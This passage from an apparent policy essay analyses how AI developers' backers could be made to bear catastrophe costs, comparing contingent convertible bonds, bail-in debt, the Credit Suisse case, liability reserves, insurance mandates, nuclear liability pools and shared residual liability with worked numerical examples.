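2. If the insurance price rises above a threshold, such as an average of 100 basis points over a month, the bank can sell new shares to bring it down.
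3. If the price stays too high, the regulator examines the bank. If the debt turns out to be safe, the regulator declares the bank sound and puts in some public money to prove that it means it.
4. If the debt is at risk, the regulator cancels it, replaces the chief executive and wipes out the shareholders. A receiver sells or refinances the bank and uses the cash to pay the holders of the canceled debt, who still lose at least 20%, say, of what they were owed.

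The compulsory loss in the last step keeps the insurance price informative. If the regulator always intervened early enough for creditors to recover everything, nobody would need the insurance, and its price would stay low even at a failing bank. The examination in the third step protects a healthy bank from speculators who try to force its liquidation by driving up the insurance price.

Hart and Zingales remark that their model describes a regular company such as General Motors as well as it describes a bank, and that the mechanism may suit other firms that are too big to fail. An AI developer's long-term debt could rank behind victims' claims, as a bank's ranks behind deposits. But the price of insuring that debt would depend little on the risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, as in the earlier example, and would cost bondholders everything, their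 expected loss from it is only 0.1% a year, or 10 basis points. A price war or a failed fundraising would probably push the price past a threshold of 100 basis points long before a dangerous model did.

### A CoCo for an AI developer

The trigger determines when investors lose money, but which investors lose it depends on the conversion terms. Some common terms would make shareholders less careful.

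Suppose a developer has assets worth $110 billion, counting the value of its future business. It owes $10 billion on a CoCo and has no other debt. Its 100 billion shares are therefore worth $100 billion, or $1 each. Then bad safety news, such as a near miss with one of its models, reduces the value of its assets to $80 billion and triggers the CoCo.

| Terms of the bond | New shares (billions) | Price per share | Old shareholders hold | Bondholders hold |
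|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bond, no conversion | 0 | $0.70 | $70 billion | $10 billion |
| Written off | 0 | $0.80 | $80 billion | $0 |
| Converts at $1.00 a share | 10 | $0.73 | $72.7 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Converts at $0.70 a share | 14.3 | $0.70 | $70 billion | $10 billion |
| Converts at $0.50 a share | 20 | $0.67 | $66.7 billion | $13.3 billion |

With an ordinary bond, the shareholders lose $30 billion. A write-off cuts their loss to $20 billion, because the company no longer has to repay the $10 billion. Conversion at $0.50 a share gives the bondholders 20 billion new shares, a sixth of the enlarged total, and raises the old shareholders' loss to $33.3 billion.

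The general rule follows from comparing two amounts. Let A be the value of the assets after the news, C the amount of the CoCo, N the number of old shares and p the conversion price. The old shareholders hold A − C if the bond doesn't convert and N × A/(N + C/p) if it does. The second amount is smaller only if

p < (A − C)/N

In the example, the right-hand side is (80 − 10)/100, or $0.70. Shareholders lose from conversion if the conversion price is below $0.70 and gain if it is higher. At exactly $0.70, the terms match Flannery's original proposal, and neither side gains or loses from conversion.

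These differences could change what a developer does. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the bad news this year, and a safety measure costing $1.2 billion would halve it. With an ordinary bond, the measure would save shareholders 5% of $30 billion, or $1.5 billion, so it would be worth buying. With a CoCo that converted at $0.50, it would save them $1.67 billion. With a write-off CoCo, it would save them only $1 billion, and a developer that served only its shareholders would not buy it. Investors would want more interest on the write-off bond, but a fixed rate would not change the developer's decision, just as a catastrophe bond's fixed coupon would not.

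A write-off CoCo can even let shareholders profit from an incident. If a smaller incident cut the assets by only $5 billion but still met the trigger, the shareholders would own all of the remaining $105 billion, up from $100 billion before. A developer with such a bond might be tempted to report a minor safety problem to get rid of the debt.

Harsher conversion terms avoid this but give bondholders the opposite incentive. At a conversion price of $0.50, they receive $13.3 billion in shares for a $10 billion debt, so they have a reason to hope for bad safety news and perhaps to spread it. This might be useful if they looked for real problems and publicized them, but it would be harmful if they exaggerated. Conversion only divides the remaining $80 billion between bondholders and existing shareholders, so it can't leave both groups worse off than an ordinary bond would.

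Shareholders and bondholders would both lose only if a third party received something. For instance, the contract could cancel the bond and give the 20 billion new shares to a compensation fund. The old shareholders would then hold $66.7 billion, the bondholders nothing and the fund $13.3 billion. If the trigger was a near miss, the fund could sell the shares while they still had value and keep the cash for future victims. Investors would demand a higher return on such a bond, as they would on any bond that could leave them with nothing. Bank CoCos offer no precedent for the fund.

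### When the share price is the trigger

Traders would immediately react to a safety incident at a listed developer, so a trigger based on its share price could convert the bond quickly. The trigger would be circular, though, because the share price itself depends on whether the bond converts. Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that this circularity can leave the shares with several possible prices, or with none.

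Suppose the CoCo issued by the developer in the example is written off if the share price falls to $0.75 or below, and the developer's assets are worth $80 billion. If traders expect no write-off, they value the shares at $0.70, which triggers one. If they expect a write-off, they value the shares at $0.80, which is too high to trigger it. Each expectation leads to a price that contradicts it, so the shares have no stable price.

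Now suppose that the CoCo converts at $0.50 and the assets are worth $87 billion. If traders expect no conversion, the shares trade at $0.77 and the bond does not convert. If they expect conversion, they divide the assets among 120 billion shares, and the resulting price of $0.725 triggers it. Either expectation would prove correct. A rumor could move the price between these two levels, and the bondholders would gain $4.5 billion if it caused conversion.

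Both problems disappear if the conversion price equals the trigger price of $0.75, because the bondholders then receive shares worth exactly what they were owed. Sundaresan and Wang concluded that a market trigger gives a single price only if nobody expects conversion to transfer value between shareholders and bondholders. They pointed out that this condition rules out using conversion to penalize managers for taking excessive risk. For an AI developer, losing that penalty would remove the main reason for having the CoCo.

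Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error that invalidates the theorem behind this result. They showed that a single price can exist when the terms favor bondholders and penalize shareholders, as an AI developer's CoCo would need to do. When trading is continuous, the share price begins to fall before it reaches the trigger because traders anticipate the dilution. It then reaches the trigger at only one level of asset value, which rules out the two prices in the example.

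This helps an AI CoCo less than a bank CoCo if safety news arrives suddenly. A bank's loans may go bad over months, whereas a serious incident could cut an AI developer's value by a quarter overnight, with no trading at the prices in between. The two-price problem might then return.

Pennacchi, Vermaelen and Wolff (2010), in *Contingent Capital*, suggested another solution, a bond that converts at a price far below the trigger price but lets shareholders buy the new shares from the bondholders at that low price. In the AI example, with assets of $80 billion and conversion at $0.50, the old shareholders could pay $10 billion for the 20 billion new shares. They would then own the whole company, leaving them with $70 billion after the payment, compared with $66.7 billion if they didn't buy. So they would pay, and the bondholders would get back exactly what they had lent. Hart and Zingales accept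 that the option solves the problem of multiple prices, but they object that it makes the bond even more lenient toward managers. The shareholders would indeed be no worse off than with an ordinary bond, though they would have to find $10 billion in cash just after a safety scare.

### What bail-in debt would add for victims

A CoCo can be written off or turned into shares after a warning. Bail-in debt is useful once a developer has caused more harm than it can pay for, because victims can then collect before the bondholders.

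Suppose a failed developer has $50 billion of assets and owes $200 billion to its victims and $30 billion to bondholders. If the two groups rank equally, as unsecured creditors normally do, the victims get 200/230 of the assets, or about $43.5 billion. If the bondholders rank behind the victims, the victims get the full $50 billion, which raises their recovery from 21.7% to 25% of what they are owed.

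The gain is small because the developer has already spent the borrowed money on chips, electricity and salaries. Whatever remains is already counted in the $50 billion. If a trustee had kept the $30 billion in Treasury securities, as with a catastrophe bond, the victims would have had $80 billion, but the developer could not have used the money to build anything.

How much victims gain depends on the size of the harm:

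| Victims are owed | Bondholders rank equally | Bondholders rank behind | Gain to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $28.6 billion | $40 billion | $11.4 billion |
| $60 billion | $33.3 billion | $50 billion | $16.7 billion |
| $200 billion | $43.5 billion | $50 billion | $6.5 billion |
| $2 trillion | $49.3 billion | $50 billion | $0.7 billion |

The change helps most when the harm is close to what the developer can pay. In a catastrophe, the victims' claims are so large that the bondholders would have received very little anyway. The change also gives bondholders hardly any further reason to worry about a catastrophe, because in the $2 trillion case they would lose 97.5% of their money if they ranked equally with the victims and 100% if they ranked behind them. It gives them much more reason to worry about smaller accidents, because their loss in the $40 billion case rises from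 $8.6 billion to $20 billion.

A developer could put its bondholders behind victims in any of the ways that banks use. The bond's terms or a law could give victims priority. A parent company could also sell the bonds and invest the money as equity in the subsidiary that trains and sells the models. Victims would then collect from the subsidiary first, and the parent's lenders would get only what was left. This would work as long as the parent had not already moved valuable assets, such as the models, out of the victims' reach. None of these arrangements would put victims ahead of secured lenders.

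When a bank fails, the authority mainly tries to keep it open because customers need access to their accounts. Someone would also have to take charge of a failed AI developer, if only to keep its most dangerous models secure. Bail-in debt could make that easier by reducing the company's debts. But the bank procedure depends on an authority that has prepared for years, and no comparable authority exists for AI developers.

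### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was the first of the world's most important banks to fail with both kinds of debt in place. After years of scandals and credit-rating downgrades, it lost deposits at a reported rate of CHF 12–15 billion a day in October 2022. On March 15, 2023, the chairman of its largest shareholder, the Saudi National Bank, publicly ruled out putting in more money, and customers withdrew deposits even faster. The Swiss central bank offered CHF 50 billion in loans the same day, but the withdrawals continued.

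The authorities had a plan for this situation, which would have wiped out the shareholders and CoCo holders and turned the bail-in bonds into shares. According to Di Stefano and colleagues, the order was ready for signature by the weekend of March 18–19. The Swiss government instead arranged for the rival bank UBS to buy Credit Suisse. It doubted that a bail-in would restore confidence by Monday, since turning debt into shares raises no cash to pay departing customers. UBS got a state guarantee covering up to CHF 9 billion of losses, and the central bank offered up to CHF 250 billion in loans.

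CoCos with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion became worthless, while holders of bail-in bonds lost nothing. Shareholders received UBS shares worth $3.25 billion, even though they were supposed to lose everything before any lender lost anything.

The outcome resembles the write-off row in the AI example. Paz Valbuena and Eidenmüller (2023), in *Bailout Blues*, note that the bonds' terms provided only for a complete write-off, while many CoCos in the eurozone turn into shares, so their holders end up no worse off than shareholders. They think the Swiss authorities probably considered it more important to placate shareholders, who could have delayed the takeover with lawsuits.

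Credit Suisse's bonds had a trigger that would write them off if the bank's capital ratio fell below 7%, but the bank still met its capital requirements when it collapsed. The authorities relied on a second trigger in the contract, called a viability event. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, said this event had occurred because the state had granted the bank extraordinary support. It also cited an emergency decree that authorized it to order the write-off.

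In October 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled for about 3,000 bondholders who had appealed, though Paz Valbuena and Eidenmüller had thought the contract was clear and the bondholders' chances slim. According to the court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), the judges found that the contractual trigger had not occurred, because the state's support provided cash and did not directly affect the bank's capital, and that the emergency decree violated the constitution. The court revoked FINMA's order but did not decide whether the bondholders would get their money back.

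FINMA appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, and the case was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The Supreme Court had just upheld the government's cancellation of bonuses for Credit Suisse's bankers and criticized the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. That ruling may be encouraging for FINMA, although it concerned a different measure. A US appeals court rejected a separate suit by bondholders against Switzerland in July 2026, according to Frank's *CS-Übernahme* (2026). IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026) mentions at least nine formal notices of dispute from bondholders under investment treaties.

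More than three and a half years after the collapse, nobody knows for certain whether the CoCo holders have lost their money. The dispute is about whether emergency loans count as the kind of support described in the contract. A contract that referred to "loss of control of an AI system" would probably lead to even more legal argument, because banks have centuries of experience with emergency loans and none with that kind of event.

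### Whether CoCos make companies safer

Before Credit Suisse, some economists cited by Choi and Zhang expected CoCos to encourage better risk management, while others warned that banks would be reluctant to issue them, partly for fear of losing an implicit government subsidy. The market evidence was mildly favorable. *CoCo Issuance and Bank Fragility* (2020), by Avdjiev and colleagues, found that the price of insurance against a bank's default fell after the bank issued CoCos, especially CoCos that convert into shares. This suggests that lenders saw the bank as safer, but not necessarily that it behaved more carefully. Part of the reason may be that CoCo holders would take losses before other lenders did.

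The same study found that share prices rose when banks issued write-off CoCos with a high trigger, but generally did not react to other CoCo issues. This is consistent with such bonds transferring value to shareholders, as in the AI example.

Di Stefano and colleagues studied how bond spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for bearing risk, changed after Credit Suisse's collapse. They used about 700,000 daily observations of bonds from 94 European banks over the following year. Swiss CoCo spreads rose by about 11%. CoCo spreads fell by about 5% in the eurozone and Britain, where regulators quickly promised that shareholders would lose money before CoCo holders.

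Spreads on bail-in debt fell everywhere, by about 13% in the eurozone, while those on ordinary senior bonds barely moved. Investors apparently thought that banks were as likely to fail as before, but that authorities were less likely to make bail-in creditors pay. Di Stefano and colleagues doubt the alternative explanation, that investors had learned that a rival could buy a failing bank. The UBS purchase needed a large state guarantee, and spreads fell most at banks with poor credit ratings, where a rescue was most likely to matter. Investors who don't expect to lose money also have less reason to watch how a bank is run, and prices of bail-in bonds reacted about a third less to banks' earnings announcements than before.

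An AI developer's bail-in debt would depend on the same belief. If lenders thought there was an even chance that the government would protect them after a catastrophe, they would demand only half as much interest for the risk. A government might well want to protect them if they included pension funds or the chip and cloud companies that the rest of the industry relied on. But rescuing the lenders of a company that had just caused mass deaths would be harder to defend than rescuing a bank's lenders.

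Australia's bank regulator, APRA, decided in December 2024 that banks should phase out CoCos from January 2027 and replace most of them with simpler bail-in debt. It doubted that CoCos would absorb losses early enough in a crisis, and it was concerned that ordinary savers held so many of them.

Choi and Zhang go further and call CoCos a failed experiment. They argue that more capital does not stop a bank run, because the bank needs cash to pay depositors and converting a bond provides none. They also argue that triggering a CoCo reveals to depositors that the bank is weak, which can start the run the bond was meant to prevent. Credit Suisse is a good example of the first argument, since it had enough capital but lost its customers' trust. It is weaker evidence for the second, because customers were leaving long before FINMA ordered the write-off.

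Neither argument applies fully to AI developers. They have no depositors, and an AI CoCo would be meant to make shareholders pay for bad safety news, which does not require new cash. But a developer that spends more than it earns keeps needing new investment, and a public trigger could frighten investors off. The company might then cut its spending, including on safety staff. Publicity also has an advantage for AI that it lacks in banking, since customers and governments would want to know that a developer had nearly lost control of a model.

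The reforms Choi and Zhang propose would suit AI less well. They want regulators to trigger CoCos early, and perhaps at several banks at once, so that nobody can tell which one is in trouble. Triggering them early would be just as valuable for AI, but if regulators converted every developer's CoCos after a near miss at one of them, shareholders of the careful developers would lose as much as those of the careless one, and each company would have less to gain from being careful.

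## Mandatory reserves, insurance and industry pools

Canceling a failed developer's bonds leaves its victims little better off, because the developer has already spent what it borrowed. Reserves, insurance and industry pools secure money, or at least a promise of it, before an accident. American nuclear plants have operated with insurance and industry pools for decades.

### Money that each developer sets aside

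A liability reserve is money that a company must set aside to pay future claims. Victims can rely on it only if it is held in safe assets, such as Treasury securities, that the company can't spend on anything else and its other creditors can't seize. Accountants also use the word "reserve" for an entry that records an expected cost, but that entry doesn't help victims if the company no longer has the cash.

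Bank capital rules limit how much of a bank's funding can come from borrowing. They don't require the bank to hold cash, so it can lend out every dollar its shareholders contributed and still comply. An AI developer that raised all its money by selling shares would satisfy almost any rule of this kind, even if it had spent the money on chips that nobody would want after an accident. A reserve rule for AI would therefore have to specify cash or something close to it.

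Reserves cost shareholders money even if nothing goes wrong. If shareholders could earn a return k by investing in the business and the account earns only r, then

yearly cost = reserve × (k − r)

The earlier example of a developer that insured itself used 20% and 4%, a gap of 16 percentage points.

In 2026, a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI proposed that developers hold in reserve a percentage of their token revenue (what they earn from selling their models' output). The percentage would depend on how well outsiders can check the developer's models. The percentages in the proposal are illustrations rather than estimates of likely losses.

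| Type of model | Evidence of safety | Reserve as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized, restricted to one field | Mathematical proofs cover more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General frontier model | Passed standard tests and outside attempts to make it misbehave; some proofs | 5–10% |
| Highly capable, with reasoning that nobody can verify | Few or no proofs | 20–35% or more |

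Suppose the developer worth $500 billion in the first example earns $40 billion a year from tokens and has a model in the bottom row. A 30% requirement means a reserve of $12 billion, which costs shareholders $1.92 billion a year. If better evidence of safety moved the model up to the middle row, at 10%, the reserve would fall to $4 billion and the yearly cost to $0.64 billion.

The $1.28 billion saving would cover the $1 billion safety measure that the owners rejected in the first example, when it saved them only $0.25 billion a year. A reserve can therefore affect a developer's decisions long before any accident, even though $12 billion would cover only 0.24% of a $5 trillion catastrophe.

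The real saving would probably be smaller. A company with $12 billion in Treasury securities is less risky than one without, so its shareholders should accept a somewhat lower return. The full 16 points is realistic only for a developer that struggles to raise more money. The developer would also get the saving for moving to another row of the table even if the model had not become safer. A model that the developer uses only internally earns no token revenue, so it would need no reserve, although it could still escape or help someone build a weapon.

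One reader of the proposal objected that banks hold capital because their failure directly causes financial losses, while people who worry about advanced AI mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods. The author agreed that the non-financial harms matter more, but replied that money is probably the only means of pressure available to policymakers. That is a fair defense of the yearly cost, which developers would feel whatever kind of harm they might cause, but it does not address victims whom money cannot compensate.

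### OpenAI's coverage and its talk of a captive

Some developers have considered setting money aside voluntarily. According to a *Financial Times* report that Dey summarized for Reuters in October 2025, OpenAI had bought coverage of up to $300 million with the help of the insurance broker Aon. One person told the newspaper that the true figure was significantly lower. All its sources agreed that the coverage fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in court.

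OpenAI had also considered setting aside some of its investors' money and discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Anthropic was partly using its own funds to cover possible settlements. The immediate worry was copyright lawsuits, which may cost billions but are not catastrophes.

A captive insurer collects premiums from the developer that owns it and pays that developer's claims. Unless it buys reinsurance, all its money comes from the developer, so it works much like a liability reserve held in a separate company. The developer's shareholders then bear every dollar it pays out, which they would not do if the developer had bought a policy from an outside insurer. But a developer that sets up a captive voluntarily can make it as small as it likes.

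### Making developers liable first

A liability insurer pays only if the policyholder owes damages, so mandatory insurance would achieve little if courts rarely held developers responsible. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes harm, because both the developer and the customer who deploys the agent influence what it does.

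In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a liability regime modeled on the one for nuclear power. Lawmakers would define "Critical AI Occurrences" as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. For these events only, the developer's liability would be strict, exclusive and limited.

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage.

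Exclusive liability means that victims can sue only the developer. Insurers can then use all the money they are willing to risk to cover that one company, instead of holding some back for its suppliers and customers. Exclusive liability would also protect some of the developer's largest backers. People harmed by an Anthropic model could not sue Amazon or Google for supplying its computing power, although both would still lose money on their Anthropic shares. Trout and colleagues point out that the developer could generally still seek a contribution from other companies.

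Trout uses "limited liability" to mean a cap on total damages. Trout argues that a company's assets already limit what victims can collect, so a cap well above those assets would barely reduce that amount and would keep premiums affordable. Trout thinks a cap much higher than $200 billion would lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care.

The $200 billion figure is out of date. It was more than either OpenAI or Anthropic was worth in 2024, but by November 2026 investors valued Anthropic at almost nine times as much. In the first example, a $200 billion cap would reduce the owners' expected loss from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion a year. To meet Trout's condition, lawmakers would have to raise the cap as the developers' ability to pay grew. That ability is hard to estimate because the developers' shares would be worth much less after a catastrophe.

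### A "narrow, deep and restrictive" insurance mandate

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Trout also argues for making it compulsory because the developers that get ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance would make them pay every year for a risk they do not believe in.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares a badly designed mandate with a better one:

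| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes, including biological weapons and infrastructure failure |
| Minimum coverage | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
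| Acceptable insurers | Almost any, including captives | Insurers with high financial ratings, but no pure captives |

Under the first mandate, insurers would compete by charging low prices, wait to see what losses came in, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Under the second, an insurer that could owe $2 billion after a single disaster would have to study the danger beforehand.

Such an insurer does not exist yet. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that some might sell a few hundred million dollars of coverage at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail well before coverage reached $2 billion. At 10%, $2 billion of coverage would cost a developer $200 million a year.

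To fill the gap, Trout proposes that policymakers encourage the developers to form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. If the developers failed to, regulators would make insurance companies provide the coverage together through a joint underwriting association. The developers should prefer the mutual because it would return any surplus to them.

A pure captive is an insurer that covers only its parent company. Trout wants to bar pure captives because Google and Microsoft would otherwise use their own and avoid outside scrutiny. A captive's managers would probably go along if the parent wanted to take more risk, even if the captive lost its good rating. Smaller developers would also suffer, because insurers might not offer the legally required coverage without the richest customers.

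These are good reasons for the ban if its purpose is to have someone independent inspect the developers, but the ban also makes backers bear less of the cost of a catastrophe. An outside insurer, like the buyers of a catastrophe bond, would take over a $2 billion loss that the developer's shareholders could have borne. A large deductible, the part of each loss that the customer must pay, would leave more of the cost with shareholders and still give the insurer a reason to inspect.

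Trout accepts that insurance would do little to help the largest developers pay for a catastrophe, and estimates that no company in any industry has more than about $20 billion of liability coverage, or 0.4% of $5 trillion. The case for the mandate therefore depends mostly on whether insurers would make developers more careful. Skeptics such as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that they would.

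### What recent laws and bills require

None of the prominent American AI safety laws and bills of 2025 and 2026 appears to require developers to hold insurance or reserves. Most of them require information:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from September 2025, makes large developers report their models' risks and their safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it does not focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million.
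- A bill published by the New York State Senate would make large frontier developers write, follow and publish a safety framework. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers, would oversee them.
- The federal FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in 2026.

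Other proposals would change who is liable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October that would instead make it easier to sue developers.

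The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes the strictest liability proposal, a model bill that legislators can copy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill would exempt infrastructure providers, so it would probably protect cloud companies that also own shares in a developer.

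The summary of the model bill mentions no duty to hold insurance or reserves. Strict liability would make a developer's shareholders more likely to lose everything after a catastrophe, but it would not increase the money the company had available to compensate victims.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* supports a mandate, comparing it to car insurance, which nearly every US state requires. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates car safety and want its ratings to be accurate.

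### How nuclear plants pay for each other's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created the American nuclear liability system, and Congress has extended it until 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the following amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
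| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
| Further relief | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Nuclear plant owners pay about $1.5 million a year per site for the first layer of insurance and nothing for the second until an accident costs more than $500 million. Each owner then owes a retrospective premium, a payment that pool members owe only after one of them has an accident. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims should not have to spend years proving who was at fault.

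Victims might still wait years for the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), owners can limit their premium payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year. At that rate, the full $158 million would take more than six years to arrive.

No accident has cost enough to draw on the second layer. The most expensive was at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, where insurers eventually paid about $71 million of the $140 million available, including advances for living expenses to families who left the area. This is good evidence that ordinary insurance can pay quickly after a frightening but fairly inexpensive accident, but we can't infer much from it about how the owners of 95 reactors would behave if they all received large bills for someone else's mistake.

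Critics call the system a subsidy, because it limits what the industry can owe. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost the Japanese public more than $90 billion. The industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident involving three reactors at an American plant, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest. Supporters answer that without the system, victims might get less money or wait longer for it.

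The second layer also does little to punish the company that had the accident. An owner with one reactor owes about $158 million whether the accident happened at its own plant or another. The owner at fault would also lose its plant, but its share of the public's losses would be about 1%. Trout makes a similar complaint about the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel. Careful and careless companies pay the same rate, so the fund compensates victims without rewarding care.

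An AI pool would have far fewer members. Five developers could match the second layer if each promised $3 billion, or 0.6% of the value of a $500 billion company. They could promise $100 billion each, for a nominal total of half a trillion dollars.

Pool members' promise to pay after a catastrophe might be worth much less when victims needed the money. An AI catastrophe could lead governments to shut down similar models at every developer, and investors would probably sell shares in all the developers at once. Three Mile Island, by comparison, did not make other reactors worthless. After an AI catastrophe like this, the pool would be billing companies that could no longer pay. Regulators could make members deposit part of the money in advance, but that part would cost shareholders as much as any other reserve.

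### Pools and mutual insurers for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, April 2025) proposed that the United States build a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the largest losses.

The second tier of the nuclear scheme makes plant owners pay for accidents that are too large for their insurers. Stetler's second tier is a pool that would cover smaller, regular losses, so taxpayers would pay for catastrophes unless the government charged developers enough for its reinsurance. The scheme might stabilize the insurance market well, which is Stetler's main aim, but it would do less to move the cost of a catastrophe onto developers' backers.

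A mutual would keep more of the loss within the industry. Trout and colleagues suggest one in which frontier developers insure each other. Private insurers would contribute some expertise and capital, and the government would cover losses beyond what the mutual could pay. Every member's shareholders would contribute, and a large claim by one developer would use up money that mostly came from the others. Because no single developer would own the mutual, it should be harder for one of them to control than a pure captive.

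Shipowners have run mutual insurers for about 170 years, and these now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But the usual model for AI is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the owners of American nuclear plants set up. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practices among them. Trout describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then passed them on to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

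In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) expect an AI mutual to do similar work. It would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for joint safety research. All three work for the same AI insurance company.

NEIL is an inexact precedent for an AI mutual because plant owners formed it to protect their own property. It is the only provider of the coverage, at least $1.06 billion per site, that owners must have for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Claims from the public go to American Nuclear Insurers, which is owned by insurance companies. An AI mutual would mainly protect other people, so developers would probably join only if the law required them to insure or made them liable for each other.

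### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law under which, if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The idea comes from the funds through which American insurance companies cover the customers of a failed insurer.

Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Suppose a catastrophe costs $900 billion and the responsible developer can pay $500 billion. Four equally risky rivals would each owe $100 billion of the remaining $400 billion. If one of them had half the risk score of the others, it would owe about $57 billion, and the other three would owe about $114 billion each.

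Charging developers according to their risk should encourage care, but the suggested measures, such as computing power and revenue, mostly reflect size. A developer that spent another $1 billion on testing would owe just as much as before. It could lower its share of the bill only by becoming smaller, unless the regulator also counted safety practices.

The effect on incentives is clearest in a catastrophe that ruins every developer. Suppose five developers are each worth $500 billion and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing $5 trillion of harm. Suppose also, generously, that the rivals' shares keep their value until damages are due.

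| Per year | Each pays only for its own accidents | Shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm caused by all five | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Expected loss of each developer's shareholders | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Proportion of the harm that shareholders bear | 10% | 50% |
| Saving to a developer that halves its own risk | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Saving to all five if one of them halves its risk | $0.25 billion | $1.25 billion |

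Shared liability among five developers increases their shareholders' expected losses fivefold, but a developer gains no more than before from making its own models safer, because its shareholders would already have lost everything if it caused a catastrophe. The added losses come from catastrophes caused by the other four companies. If a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk at one developer, no developer would buy it alone, but the five would gain as a group from buying it.

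Friedman considers whether developers might take more risk if they knew that rivals would pay. Under the arrangement in the table they would not, because rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. Friedman calls this an exhaustion threshold and thinks it is probably the cleanest safeguard, but sees a case for exceptions when a failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or when a less scrupulous company might buy what is left of it.

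A lower threshold would weaken the incentive. If rivals had to pay everything above $100 billion, the responsible developer would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe instead of $500 billion, and halving its risk would save it $50 million a year instead of $250 million. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay. This would restore some of the incentive if the developer survived and earned enough to repay the loans.

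Friedman also argues that any remaining moral hazard could be useful, because developers who expected a rival to become reckless would have more reason to stop it. This benefit depends on whether developers are able to stop a rival.

### Watching rivals, free-riding and keeping newcomers out

Developers know more about each other's technology than a regulator does and can react faster. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling models, and perhaps form a mutual insurer. Many of the largest American law firms insure each other through mutuals even though they compete for clients, and the nuclear institute shows that an industry can discipline its own members.

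The nuclear comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI. When the institute began, most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing each other their problems. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and the details that show a model is dangerous might also help a rival build a better one. An independent inspector who reported only the safety findings would help. Friedman would also write an antitrust exemption into the law, to remove any doubt that rivals may cooperate on safety.

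Even with good information, each developer would be tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose all five agree to adopt the $1 billion measure. Each pays $1 billion a year and its expected loss falls by $1.25 billion, so they all gain. But a developer that quietly dropped the measure would save $1 billion and add only $0.25 billion to its own expected loss, while adding a combined $1 billion to the expected losses of the other four. If all five reasoned this way, the agreement would collapse.

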